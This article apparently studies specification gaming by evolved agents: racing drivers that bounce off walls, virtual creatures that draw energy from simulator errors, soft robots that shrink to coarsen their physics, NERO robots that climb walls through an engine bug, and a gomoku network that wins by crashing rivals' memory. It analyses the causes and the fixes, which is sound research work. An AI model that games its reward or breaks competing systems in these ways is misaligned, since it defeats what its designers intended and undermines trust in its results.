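Ebner and Tiede report no wall exploit, but their set-up made one unlikely. The steering formula could use the difference between the distances to the left and right edges, which helps a car stay in the middle. In the most successful experiments, they added a hand-written driver that steered by this difference to the first generation. Drivers from their initial experiments, which used only one track, did badly on tracks they hadn't seen.

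A driver penalised only for leaving the track can stay safe by driving slowly. To prevent this, Cussat-Blanc, Disset and Sanchez, in *Dangerousness Metric for Gene Regulated Car Driving*, gave each TORCS driver a time limit for every section of the road. The limit became shorter with each section completed, so the driver had to speed up. The trial ended when the car left the track or ran out of time, and the fitness was the distance covered. After training on three tracks, the best driver could get round every track and drove very safely. It was still too slow to win a competition, and the researchers added a measure of how dangerous the next bend was so that the driver could adjust its speed.

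A developer can combine ending the trial with a fixed penalty. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025), a reinforcement-learning project in TORCS, gives 100 points for reaching the finish and deducts 10 if the car leaves the track, turns back or suffers any damage. Each of these events also ends the run, so a car cannot gain time from a rebound. But cars early in training crash almost immediately and get little practice on the rest of the course.

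### Charging for speed instead of the crash

In *EVOR* (2014), Nallaperuma, Neumann and colleagues deducted points before the car hit anything. Their TORCS driver runs an evolutionary algorithm during the race. It repeatedly makes a random change to the steering or acceleration, predicts the car's path, and keeps the change if that path scores at least as well as the old one.

The path earns points for staying away from the edges of the road. The program also adds the predicted speed to the score if the car could stop before the path meets an edge, and subtracts it if not. A car predicted to reach the edge at 40 metres per second would therefore go from gaining 40 points to losing 40 as soon as it could no longer stop in time.

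Under this rule, a driver cannot gain from a rebound that the program predicts, because the driver has already been penalised for the speed that would cause it. But the rule depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which treats the car's path as a straight line over short distances. Nallaperuma and colleagues found the basic rule safe but not very efficient, and adjusted it to allow faster cornering. The resulting driver beat the best existing AI drivers on a wide range of tracks.

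A developer can also limit the reward for speed. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) describes drivers for races in the space game Xpilot. They earn a speed bonus of up to 50 points, but only while they are alive and making progress. A driver that completes a circuit also receives (baseline time − its own time + 75)^1.2 points, or about 178 points for matching the baseline, so a driver cannot make up for failing to finish by going fast.

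With all these scores, the developer must decide in advance how many seconds a crash is worth. Ebner and Tiede mention an experiment by Alexandros Agapitos, Togelius and others that treated distance, speed and the number of collisions as separate objectives. A fast driver that crashes and a slower one that doesn't can then both survive, because neither is better on every objective. The developer can choose between the resulting drivers instead of guessing the right penalty, but still has to reject the ones that use the walls.

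### The drivers that did use the walls

The clearest records of bred drivers using walls come from the University of Essex, where the score had no crash penalty. The clock-driven cars, a failed design, bounced halfway round the track. The successful design, which had wall sensors, also made use of collisions. Togelius and Lucas report that these cars drove at close to full speed, cut corners "incredibly close" and crashed into walls only where the rebound helped them. The best of ten such drivers scored 16.04, a little over three laps, narrowly beating the best human score of 15.97.

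Whether the rebound was an exploit depends on the game. Togelius and Lucas simulated toy cars, which are light and sturdy enough to bounce off a wall and keep going, so the rebound might have worked on the real track. It would look absurd in a game about full-sized racing cars.

Hitting walls also did little to lower a car's score. When Togelius and Lucas removed the wall sensors, the cars hit the same protruding wall once every lap, but their average score was still 11.76, almost the same as the conference delegates' average.

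A penalty would have been difficult to set here. The best driver scored about 0.03 points per time step, so a rebound that saved five steps gained it 0.16 points. A penalty of 0.2 points per hit would have outweighed that gain. But a beginner that scored 2 points and hit the wall ten times would have ended with zero, no better than a car that stood still. The developer could avoid this by adding the penalty only after the drivers have learned to get round the track.

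Later work at Essex penalised collisions through the simulator's physics instead. Togelius (2007), in *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, describes a revised simulator in which hitting a wall halves the car's speed and sets it turning. He argues that the loss of speed and the unpredictable bounce make it hard for a driver to consistently exploit collisions in ways that would not work with a real toy car. In his experiments with this simulator, he also varied the starting position slightly and added noise to the sensors, which makes a precisely aimed rebound harder to repeat.

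The results fit his argument. The best drivers for the easier tracks got round quickly without hitting the walls, and he mentions no bouncing in his section on observed driving behaviour. But he had also changed the physics, the tracks and the noise since the first experiments, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the collision rule alone.

Those experiments also contained a bug that no driver exploited. The sensor for the next point on the course did not distinguish between a point ahead of the car and one behind it, and some cars lost their direction and drove backwards. Driving backwards lowered their score, so selection worked against it. Togelius discovered the bug only after publishing the results. When he and his colleagues repeated some of the experiments with a working sensor, the drivers did somewhat better.

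He did observe a habit that the score did not account for. One driver kept steering left and right when it ran parallel to a wall, so the car seemed to shake. Drivers also switched the power on and off rapidly to hold a steady speed. An engineer might do the same with on/off controls, but no human player could, so it would reveal that the opponent was a computer. Cussat-Blanc and colleagues saw similar swerving in their TORCS driver and eliminated it by ending any trial in which the car swerved continuously.

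None of the accounts of the evolved drivers in Matica Karts, IndyCar Series, Carvatar, RARS, TORCS or the Essex simulator describes them sliding along the outer wall of a bend instead of braking, although this is a familiar story about bred racing drivers. The story is plausible because a penalty per contact would reward such sliding. The closest documented behaviour is the rebounding at Essex, and the drivers that followed the outer wall there did not touch it.

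## Virtual creatures that drew free energy from the physics

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures that exploited small errors in how his simulator computed motion. Some of these errors gave a moving body energy that had no physical source, so the creatures' tricks could not have worked outside the simulator. The rebounds at Essex, which gained a car a little time, might have worked with a real toy car.

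Sims built his creatures from rigid blocks connected by joints. The genome described both the body and the network that drove the muscles, so they could change together. He typically bred 300 creatures at a time, kept the best fifth, and continued for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of a parallel supercomputer. He bred different populations for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light.

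He also bred some creatures as opponents. Two of them started on opposite sides of a cube, and after eight simulated seconds each received a score based on its distance from the cube:

score = 1 + (rival's distance − own distance) / (rival's distance + own distance)

A creature that finished 1 metre from the cube while its rival was 3 metres away scored 1.5, and the rival scored 0.5. Keeping the rival away from the cube therefore also raised a creature's score. One creature nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.

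Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the web page for his video of the results, mentions a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, give the fullest account of these methods. They published it more than two decades after the experiments, but Sims had already described one exploit (the falling bodies) and its fix in 1994.

### Bodies that fell over

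Sims scored the walkers by their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements, but they became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some turned somersaults to keep moving after the fall.

The simulator computed these falls correctly, but the scoring was flawed because it rewarded a creature for energy it had only because it started the trial upright. When a thin pole 4 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre moves 2 metres sideways, which averages 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Such scores are hard to beat in the first generations, when most random bodies can barely move.

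Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. The simulator ran without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height. An unstable tower fell during this period, so the fall did not count toward its score.

Settling does not stop a tower with a base broad enough to keep it upright. The tower can stand through the settling period, push itself over once scoring starts, and get credit for the fall. In the cube contest, Sims also made each creature start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller bodies started further back. Some competitors still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward and landing on top of it. Sims listed this combination of falling and reaching among the methods that worked.

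The same kind of problem arose in water, where a creature could gain a lot from a single push. Sims gave more weight to a swimmer's speed near the end of the trial, so that it had to keep moving. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine and had more trouble with this problem than Sims did. Their first score, the distance a creature's centre of mass moved, favoured swimmers that gave one thrust and then glided to a halt. Weighting the later part of the trial helped somewhat, but populations still often got stuck with one-push swimmers.

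Taylor and Massey thought a longer trial might have helped in some cases. Suppose one creature glides 2 metres after a single push while another paddles steadily at 0.1 metres per second. After ten seconds the paddler has covered only 1 metre and loses. After 50 seconds it has covered 5 metres and wins, but the trial takes five times as much computation.

Other bodies in their experiments started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by how far its least-moved body part had travelled. They concluded that a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but writing one defeated part of their purpose, which was to evolve creatures from a simple description of the task.

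### Swimmers that twitched

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator initially computed motion with Euler's method, which worked well for typical movement but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Euler's method uses a part's velocity and acceleration at one moment to jump ahead by one time step, called dt:

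new position = old position + old velocity × dt

new velocity = old velocity + old acceleration × dt

The trouble is easiest to see with a part that swings back and forth on a spring. Its acceleration is −ω² times its position, where ω (omega) measures how fast it swings. At ω = 20 per second, it swings back and forth about three times a second.

Suppose this part is momentarily still, 1 centimetre from its resting point, and the time step is 0.01 seconds. Its acceleration is −400 cm/s², so after one step its velocity is −4 cm/s. Its position is still 1 centimetre, because Euler's method used the old velocity, which was zero. The part has gained speed while the spring is as stretched as before, so its energy per unit of mass, ½ × (velocity² + ω² × position²), has risen by 4 per cent, from 200 to 208.

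The gain is the same at every point of the swing. Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, derives the general rule, which is that each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ω × dt)²

With ω = 20 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the part's energy is multiplied by 1.04 at each step. After one second, or 100 steps, it has 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, times its original energy. With ω = 2, the factor is only 1.0004, and the part gains about 4 per cent in a second. Water resistance would easily hide so small a gain, which fits the report that the method worked for typical motion.

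Muscles move a creature's joints, along with any springs, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. But they show why fast twitching would help a creature swim. The error adds energy to the moving part, which transfers some of it to the water as thrust.

Muscle strength may also explain why the twitching parts were small. In Sims's published system, the strength of a joint depended on the cross-section of the larger of the two parts it connected, so a small flap on a big body had a strong muscle and little mass to move.

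### Shorter steps and better integrators

The most obvious remedy is a shorter time step. The table shows the energy of a swinging part after one second, as a multiple of its starting energy.

| Time step | ω = 2 | ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.04 | 50 |
| 0.001 s | 1.004 | 1.49 |
| 0.0001 s | 1.0004 | 1.04 |

The simulator needs a hundred times as many steps to make the fast part as accurate as the slow one, and even then some error remains. IPPP Durham's *Harmonic motion*, a set of physics notes, tests steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds on a pendulum and shows that the energy gain shrinks with smaller steps but always appears if the pendulum swings long enough.

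A genetic algorithm makes this worse because the creatures can evolve to offset a shorter time step. The total energy gain over a fixed time is roughly proportional to ω² × dt. If the developer makes the step ten times shorter, a part that twitches about 3.2 times faster gains as much energy as before. A shorter step is therefore safest when combined with a limit on how fast the parts can move.

Changing the method can help more than shortening the step. The semi-implicit version of Euler's method updates one quantity first and uses its new value to update the other, which takes no extra work. Roussel shows that this stops the steady growth in energy, because the method exactly preserves a quantity close to the true energy. For the part with ω = 20 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy varies between about 9 per cent below and 11 per cent above its starting value, however long the simulation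 runs.

By the time Sims published his results, his simulator used the more elaborate Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which computes the forces at several points within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step. An ordinary fourth-order Runge-Kutta method would change the energy of the fast part by less than 0.01% in a second.

Whether the error adds or removes energy also matters. In Harvey Mudd College's *Differential Equations*, a Runge-Kutta solver simulating a swinging mass slowly loses energy, and stricter error limits reduce the loss but don't stop it. A steady loss would be as bad as a steady gain for someone studying planets over millions of years, but it is much less serious for someone breeding swimmers, because a creature that loses energy by twitching has no advantage over one that doesn't.

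Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

Taylor and Massey's experience supports the warning. They limited the forces on the joints, but some creatures still moved too violently for the simulator's steps of 0.05 seconds, and the errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey therefore counted the engine's warnings and ended the trial of any creature that caused too many. They also ended a trial if the speeds showed that the body had already blown apart. These checks do not correct the physics, and errors too small to trigger them can still add to the score. But they take little computation, and Taylor and Massey expected any physics engine to need something similar.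 A bug in a different commercial engine later let the robots in NERO walk up walls.

### Jumpers, and the gap between two time steps

When Sims bred creatures to jump, some exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". They report that the creatures evolved legitimate ways of moving after Sims patched the fault, but they don't describe the patch.

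They also don't explain exactly what went wrong at the corners. Such errors often occur because a simulator checks for contact only at the end of each time step. Suppose the underside of a 1-kilogram part is 3 centimetres above the ground and moving down at 10 metres per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it moves 10 centimetres before the next check and ends up 7 centimetres below the surface. If the surface were a shelf 5 centimetres thick, a thin part could pass completely through it, and the simulator would miss the collision.

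If the ground is solid, the simulator does detect the overlap and has to push the part out. It can treat the surface as a stiff spring that pushes harder the deeper the part has sunk. If the spring pushes with 400 newtons per centimetre, the force at 7 centimetres is 2,800 newtons. Over the next step, this force changes the part's velocity by 28 metres per second. The part was moving down at 10 metres per second and now moves up at 18, with more than three times the kinetic energy it had before it hit the ground.

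The part reached a depth of 7 centimetres without slowing down, so the push back out gave it energy it had not lost on the way in. A real springy surface would have slowed the part on the way in and returned at most the same energy on the way out.

Sims's published simulator guarded against this by going back and shortening the step whenever a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre, the part in the example could travel at most 4 centimetres, so the step would shrink from 0.01 to 0.004 seconds. The simulator also used springs only for slow contacts. For fast ones, it changed the velocities directly, so the strength of the push did not depend on how deep the part had sunk.

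### Soft robots that shrank

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Wyoming bred soft-bodied robots, nearly twenty years after Sims. They built each robot from small cubic cells on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. A cell could be empty or contain one of four materials. Two of these acted as muscles, swelling and shrinking in opposite rhythm, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. Each run bred 30 robots for 1,000 generations. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles.

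Lehman and colleagues, including Nick Cheney, describe an exploit from this work. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short its time steps had to be for each robot, using shorter steps for robots with more cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps before the simulator detected the overlap and pushed them back up. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

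The physics is the same as for the falling part above, except that the robot's own body determined the length of the time step. A creature in Sims's simulator could only adapt to the accuracy the program offered, while a soft robot could also make its simulator less accurate by being small.

The simulator's own documentation gives a slightly different rule. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, treat the connection between two neighbouring cells as a spring and set the step from the fastest-vibrating connection in the body:

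dt < 1 / (2π × ω_max), where ω = √(stiffness / mass)

If the stiff material is 100 times as stiff as the soft one, a robot with two stiff cells side by side needs time steps a tenth as long as a robot with only soft cells. This rule doesn't depend on the number of cells, so a small robot would get longer steps only because it had fewer places for a stiff connection. Cheney's project may have used a modified rule, or the later account may have simplified it. Under either rule, the body's shape and material affect how finely the program simulates it.

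Hiller and Lipson also deliberately made the floor soft, only as stiff as the cell touching it, because a very stiff floor would have required very short time steps in every robot's simulation. They acknowledged that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases" but judged the overall behaviour appropriate. The compromise is reasonable for simulating how a given object bounces, but riskier when a genetic algorithm tries 30,000 robots in a run and keeps the ones that travel furthest.

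Euler's method was probably not the cause this time. Hiller and Lipson call their method double Euler integration, but their formulas compute the new position from the new momentum, which makes it the semi-implicit version. That version does not steadily add energy. They chose it over Runge-Kutta because Runge-Kutta predicts ahead within each step, which does not suit friction that suddenly sticks or slips.

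Friction may help explain why the robots drifted instead of bouncing on the spot. In this simulator, a cell pressed against the floor stays put until the sideways force is large enough to overcome friction. A cell that has just been pushed upwards carries no weight, so it can move freely. A rapidly vibrating robot would therefore have many brief chances to slide forward.

The team increased the damping when a cell touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time step calculation to reduce how far cells sank into the floor.

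The damping removes energy from the bounce. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014) describes a setting that ranges from no damping to just enough to stop a rebound. Damping makes the exploit less effective but leaves the faulty overlap in place, and too much of it would also hinder a robot that hops legitimately. The minimum size blocks the particular method the robots had used, but it also rules out small robots that move without exploiting the fault. Only the new time-step calculation addresses the cause. Lehman and colleagues do not report testing the changes separately, so it is unclear whether the new calculation alone would have been enough.

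The minimum size may also have mattered because, in some experiments, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for the number of cells they used. They multiplied each robot's distance by 1 − (cells / 1,000), so a robot with 400 cells kept 60 per cent of its distance, while one with eight cells would have kept more than 99 per cent. Without a lower limit, this score would have favoured the tiny bodies that the simulator handled worst.

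The finished experiments produced robots that galloped, inched along like caterpillars or pulled themselves forward with a trunk. Some also moved by bouncing their rear end up and down, a gait that Cheney and colleagues named the Jitter and that appeared only in runs with a penalty. They treat it as legitimate, and a soft body probably could move this way. But it looks rather like the vibrating exploit, and only the forces at the floor would show how much of the speed came from the muscles.

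### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague also built on Sims's work. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), extends NEAT, the method Yosh later used in Trackmania, from neural networks to whole bodies. Lehman and colleagues, including Krcah, describe how his attempt to breed jumping creatures went wrong twice because of the score.

Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved. If a 15-centimetre jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it scores about 14.5 centimetres. Any uniform tower taller than 29 centimetres scores higher without moving.

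He then changed the score to reward getting off the ground. The program identified the block closest to the ground at the start of the test and used the greatest height that block reached as the score, so a motionless tower scored zero.

Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a head made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over. The program was tracking the foot block, so a longer pole earned a higher score.

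The repair worked against the towers, but it rewarded a new kind of tall body. Both scores measured a jump by the height of a single point. A third score could measure how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height, so that a body that only falls scores nothing. But a creature could then score by starting flat on the ground and standing up, much like the unfolding swimmers that Taylor and Massey saw. The table compares the three scores, in centimetres, for invented but plausible bodies.

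| Body | Greatest height of centre | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Rise of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm jumper that clears 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 cm tower that stands still | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head that turns over | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| Flat body, 4 cm high, that stands up to 60 cm | 30 | 0 | 28 |

Each of these scores ranks some other body above a real jumper. A developer could put the jumper first by using the smaller of the last two scores. This would still fail against a long body that starts with its front end lowest and rears up on its back end, because its front end and centre would both rise without the creature leaving the ground.

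## Robots that walked up walls in NERO

The University of Texas at Austin released NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) in 2005. It uses a commercial engine called Torque for its physics and has players breed the robots, whereas Sims wrote his own simulator and bred his own creatures. Each player trains a squad of simulated robots that begin with no skills, then sends it to fight a squad that someone else has trained.

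Kenneth Stanley proposed NERO at a conference in August 2003, according to the Neural Networks Research Group, the university group that developed it. The team had a playable version by May 2004 and released version 1.0 in June 2005. In the original battle mode, each side has 20 robots, five hits destroy a robot, and the players can only watch.

### Breeding while the game runs

*Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes rtNEAT, a real-time version of the NEAT method that Yosh used in Trackmania. rtNEAT replaces one robot's network at a time while the game runs. If it replaced a whole generation together, every robot's behaviour would change at once, with long gaps in which nothing changed.

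Training starts with 50 robots, whose simple networks have random weights. They leave a "factory", spend a limited time on the field, and return to the factory before re-entering. Every 20 ticks of the game clock, rtNEAT removes one of the worst networks and replaces it with a child of two good ones. The robot's body stays in the game, so the player hardly notices the change.

rtNEAT cannot remove a new network during its first 500 ticks, which gives the algorithm time to evaluate it. In that time the algorithm makes 25 other replacements, so half of the 50 robots are always too young to remove. If it made a replacement every 10 ticks, all 50 would be too young to remove.

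The method also groups similar networks into species and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. This lets a new kind of network survive while it still performs poorly, whether its behavior is the start of a tactic or of an exploit.

A trick has to work fairly often to last, because each robot's fitness is an average over its visits to the field. Once a robot has made a few visits, the latest one counts for half. If an established robot with a fitness of 0 scores 8 on one lucky visit, its fitness rises to 4, then falls to 2 and 1 if it scores 0 on the next two.

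Breeding is fast enough to watch. In ten runs, 90 per cent of the robots had learned to approach a stationary enemy after an average of 99.7 seconds.

### How the player's sliders become a score

A robot's network receives the direction and closeness of enemies, the distance to walls and other objects at several angles, the line of enemy fire, and whether an enemy is directly ahead. Its outputs turn the robot left or right, move it forward or back, and fire its gun. The standard outputs don't include jumping or climbing.

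NERO's developers used a script, rather than the genetic algorithm, to aim each robot's gun at a nearby enemy. Robots learning to aim fired in all directions for a long time, which was unpleasant to watch.

The player writes the fitness function by moving sliders. Each one rewards or punishes a behaviour, such as approaching enemies, hitting a target or getting hit. The game converts each measurement to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, then multiplies it by the slider setting and adds up the results:

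fitness = slider₁ × z₁ + slider₂ × z₂ + …

If the robots hit the target four times on average, with a standard deviation of two, a robot with eight hits has a z-score of 2. At a slider setting of 0.5, this adds 1 point to its fitness.

Unlike Carvatar's score, NERO's is a z-score, so it stays the same whether distances are measured in metres or feet. But a behaviour's score depends on what the rest of the squad is doing, which matters when a robot discovers an exploit.

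### The climb and the repair

Players could place walls on the training field to teach the robots to go round them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the vertical walls and over to the other side. Lehman and colleagues report that this happened consistently and attribute it to a little-known bug in Torque. Their co-authors include Stanley and Miikkulainen, so the account is first-hand, though it was published more than a decade later.

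The account is too brief to explain the bug. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) quotes an earlier, less certain wording, in which the cause is "apparently" a little-known bug. The bug may have been a collision fault like the ones in Sims's simulator, but nobody has published the details.

Lehman and colleagues write only that the NERO team "had to plug this loophole" and that the robots then walked round the walls. They don't say whether the programmers changed the engine, the walls or the way the robots moved, or whether anyone tested the repair by trying to breed robots that could still climb the walls.

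Stanley and colleagues do not mention the climbing in their 2005 paper, but they describe robots that learned to go round walls. The players added walls one at a time until the robots could get through a whole maze. The robots did this by following any wall in their way until they found an opening, and they could also get through quite different mazes.

Later retellings have added details. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* places the climb in "one particular match" and describes the robots turning back and forth. Neither detail is in the first-hand account, which describes the climb as a problem in training. The turning is plausible, given the commands the robots had.

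### Why climbing paid

The score rewarded robots for getting close to an enemy, whatever route they took. A robot that climbed over the wall scored as high as one that walked around it, and higher if it arrived sooner and the score counted time spent near the enemy.

Going round the wall may also have been harder to learn. Suppose a robot stands at the middle of a 30-metre wall, with the enemy 20 metres away on the other side. To go round, it must first walk 15 metres sideways, which leaves it √(15² + 20²) = 25 metres from the enemy. If its time runs out there and the score uses the final distance, selection favours a robot that kept pushing against the wall and stayed 20 metres away.

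The recommended order of training would have made this worse. The Neural Networks Research Group's manual for NERO 2.0 tells players to start with an enemy in the open, wait until the robots approach it, and then put a wall in between. Robots trained this way already run straight at the enemy, so many of them will run into the new wall and keep pushing. Because their steering differs slightly, they end up trying many ways of pushing against it. The manual also suggests giving robots more time on the field for complex tasks, which would help them get around the wall.

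The z-scores would have given the first climber a very large advantage. Suppose 49 robots are stuck at the wall, all at the same distance from the enemy, and one gets over. If the game calculates z-scores across all 50 robots, the climber gets 7, the highest possible in a group of that size, and the others each get about −0.14. These scores are the same whether the climber gets one metre closer or twenty. If the player has also set an equally strong penalty for getting hit, the penalty can cancel the climber's advantage only if the climber is the only robot hit.

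As climbing spreads, the advantage shrinks but never disappears. When 25 robots can climb and 25 are still stuck, the climbers have a z-score of 1 and the others have −1. Once 49 can climb, the last robot stuck at the wall has a z-score of −7, and rtNEAT will probably remove it as soon as it is old enough.

The player had no good way to penalize walking up walls. A penalty for approaching the enemy would also have punished the robots that walked around the walls, and none of the sliders that Stanley and colleagues list measures height. The fault was in the simulator, so the developers had to deal with it.

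### Why a tester would probably miss it

A person testing a wall would walk into it, perhaps at a few angles, and find it solid. To find the bug, a tester would have had to repeat a particular wiggle against the wall for long enough to rise, and had no reason to try this. The game let people control an enemy robot with a joystick, but a network chooses a new action at every tick and can reverse its steering faster than a person can.

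The robots also spent far more time at the walls than a tester would. In *AI versus AI*, a review of version 1.01, Willis describes new robots running in circles and firing blindly at walls. The 50 robots on the field try many odd movements at once, and one that rises even slightly may have descendants that rise further.

Torque's physics is also slightly random, so no game runs the same way twice. A tester who once saw a robot on top of a wall might have been unable to reproduce it. A genetic algorithm is less affected by this randomness because it repeatedly tests the networks that did well and averages their results.

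### When the player writes the score

Stanley and colleagues distinguish games whose characters learn only before release from games whose characters keep learning during play. In the first kind, the developer can breed opponents, inspect them and freeze the ones that play well. The developer can still miss an exploit, but the frozen opponents will not develop new ones. They also cannot adapt to the player. Stanley and colleagues warn that characters in the second kind may learn idiosyncratic behaviours or fail to learn at all.

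NERO has to be the second kind, because training the robots is the game. The developers cannot inspect squads that players have not yet trained, or test every way of scoring them. Version 2.0 has six objectives that a player can reward, punish or ignore, which gives 3⁶, or 729, combinations before counting the strength of each setting. Players can also add walls of any size, place several types of enemy and save their own maps.

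Players together also breed far more robots than the developers can. Suppose one new network in a million exploits a certain fault. A team that breeds 20,000 networks during testing has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. If a thousand players then breed 1,000 networks each, the chance that at least one player sees it is about 63 per cent. The wall-climbing wiggle was common enough for the team to catch before release, but a rarer exploit could easily have been missed. Stanley and colleagues suggested using rtNEAT in online games that run for months or years, where there would be many more trials.

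Players can also choose rewards and penalties that produce bad behavior, even if the physics has no flaws. Willis had a squad that chased down enemies, but then he set the penalty for getting hit too high, and within minutes the robots became cowards. An example with z-scores shows how this can happen. Suppose half the robots attack and get hit while the other half hang back and don't. On both measures, the attackers have a z-score of 1 and the others −1, so the robots that hang back score higher whenever the penalty is larger than the reward. With a reward of 0.5 for approaching and a penalty of 0.6 for getting hit, the attackers score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the others score 0.1.

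Leaving the penalty out causes the opposite problem. Robots take no damage in training, so they have little reason to avoid bullets, but in battle the fifth hit destroys them. The drivers in RARS had the same weakness.

An exploit also becomes harder to define when the player sets the goal. When Stanley's team trained robots to avoid an enemy, the robots ran away backwards, which let them keep shooting. The team hadn't planned this but welcomed it as a sensible tactic within the rules. A player might equally have welcomed a squad that climbed walls, since it met the goals set with the sliders and would have had an advantage in battle. In one arena, for example, it could have gone straight over the long wall between the two sides. An opponent whose robots had learned to walk round the wall could reasonably have called this cheating.

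A player who doesn't like a robot's behaviour can "smite" it, which heavily penalises the robot and sends it back to the factory. This works even if no slider covers the behaviour, but it punishes only one robot at a time, while the sliders keep rewarding every other robot that does the same thing. The "converge" command copies one robot's network to the whole squad, so a player who chose the robot that reached the enemy first, without watching how it got there, could spread an exploit to every robot.

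Repairing the game after release would have been slow. Willis reports that Torque's licence prevented the team from publishing the game's source code, so players could not fix bugs themselves. Students wrote much of the game for a university class, and experienced developers left when they graduated. After version 1.1 in November 2005, the next major release was 2.0. Even after a repair, any robots in players' saved squads that relied on the fault would have kept making the same movements until the player retrained them.

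No later exploit of this kind is well documented. In *NERO game evolves to version 2.0*, Willis reports a crash during a very long training session and several display problems, but no robots exploiting the physics. Lehman and colleagues include only the wall-climbing from NERO. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the released game was free of exploits, because few people were in a position to report one. The players' forum had little activity when Willis reviewed version 1.01, and a player whose squad won in a strange way might not have told anyone.

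The developers later moved to an open-source engine. *OpenNERO* (Karpov, Sheblak and Miikkulainen, 2008) presents the new platform, intended for research and teaching, and describes a version of NERO rebuilt on it as a test. Leaving Torque would have removed that engine's bug, but robots bred on the new platform could still exploit any bugs it had. Users can look for the cause in the code and fix it without waiting for the next release.

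## Opponents that won by crashing the game or their rival

A bred opponent can benefit when a rival program or the game itself stops working. In a class tournament in Texas, a neural network won matches because its moves made rival programs run out of memory. In a German strategy game, some computer players avoided losing by crashing the game.

### The far-away move at UT Austin

Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class on AI at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Lehman and colleagues, including Miikkulainen, report that the final project was a tournament of programs playing five-in-a-row (gomoku), a form of tic-tac-toe, on a board with no edges. Students could use any technique, and most wrote programs that searched ahead through possible moves.

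One entry was a neural network bred with SANE, a method from the same university. Moriarty and Miikkulainen explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* that SANE breeds a population of single neurons and combines them into networks. SANE had already produced players for Othello, where the board has only 64 squares, so a network can have one output per square and play the square with the highest output. An unlimited board would need an unlimited number of outputs, so this network gave its move as coordinates.

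Its output neurons had an exponential activation, which turns a moderate sum of weighted inputs into a very large number. Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but in the simplest version, a neuron whose weighted inputs add up to x outputs the coordinate eˣ, where e is about 2.72.

| Total of inputs (x) | Coordinate (eˣ, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | 22,026 |
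| 15 | 3.3 million |

This lets a small network choose between neighbouring squares and still reach distant ones, but it also makes enormous coordinates easy to produce. If random networks gave totals spread evenly between −20 and 20, about a third would output a coordinate above 1,000.

The genetic algorithm found that playing a move very far from the first mark right away won many games. The rival programs enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. If a rival stored the board as a rectangular grid with one byte per square, a move 22,026 rows and 22,026 columns from the first mark would require about 485 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

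Against a rival that didn't crash, the move would have wasted a turn, because a mark that far away cannot help complete a line. Suppose the network would win 30 per cent of games by playing normally, and 10 per cent if it wasted a turn and the rival survived. The far-away move then wins more games than normal play if more than about 22 per cent of rivals crash.

At least some of the programs the network played during breeding must have had this weakness. Lehman and colleagues do not say which programs these were, how many games the network won or whether anyone changed the rules afterwards. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a textbook chapter Miikkulainen co-wrote, retells the story in one sentence. It adds no independent evidence, because both accounts come from Miikkulainen, who taught the class.

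### Limiting the moves

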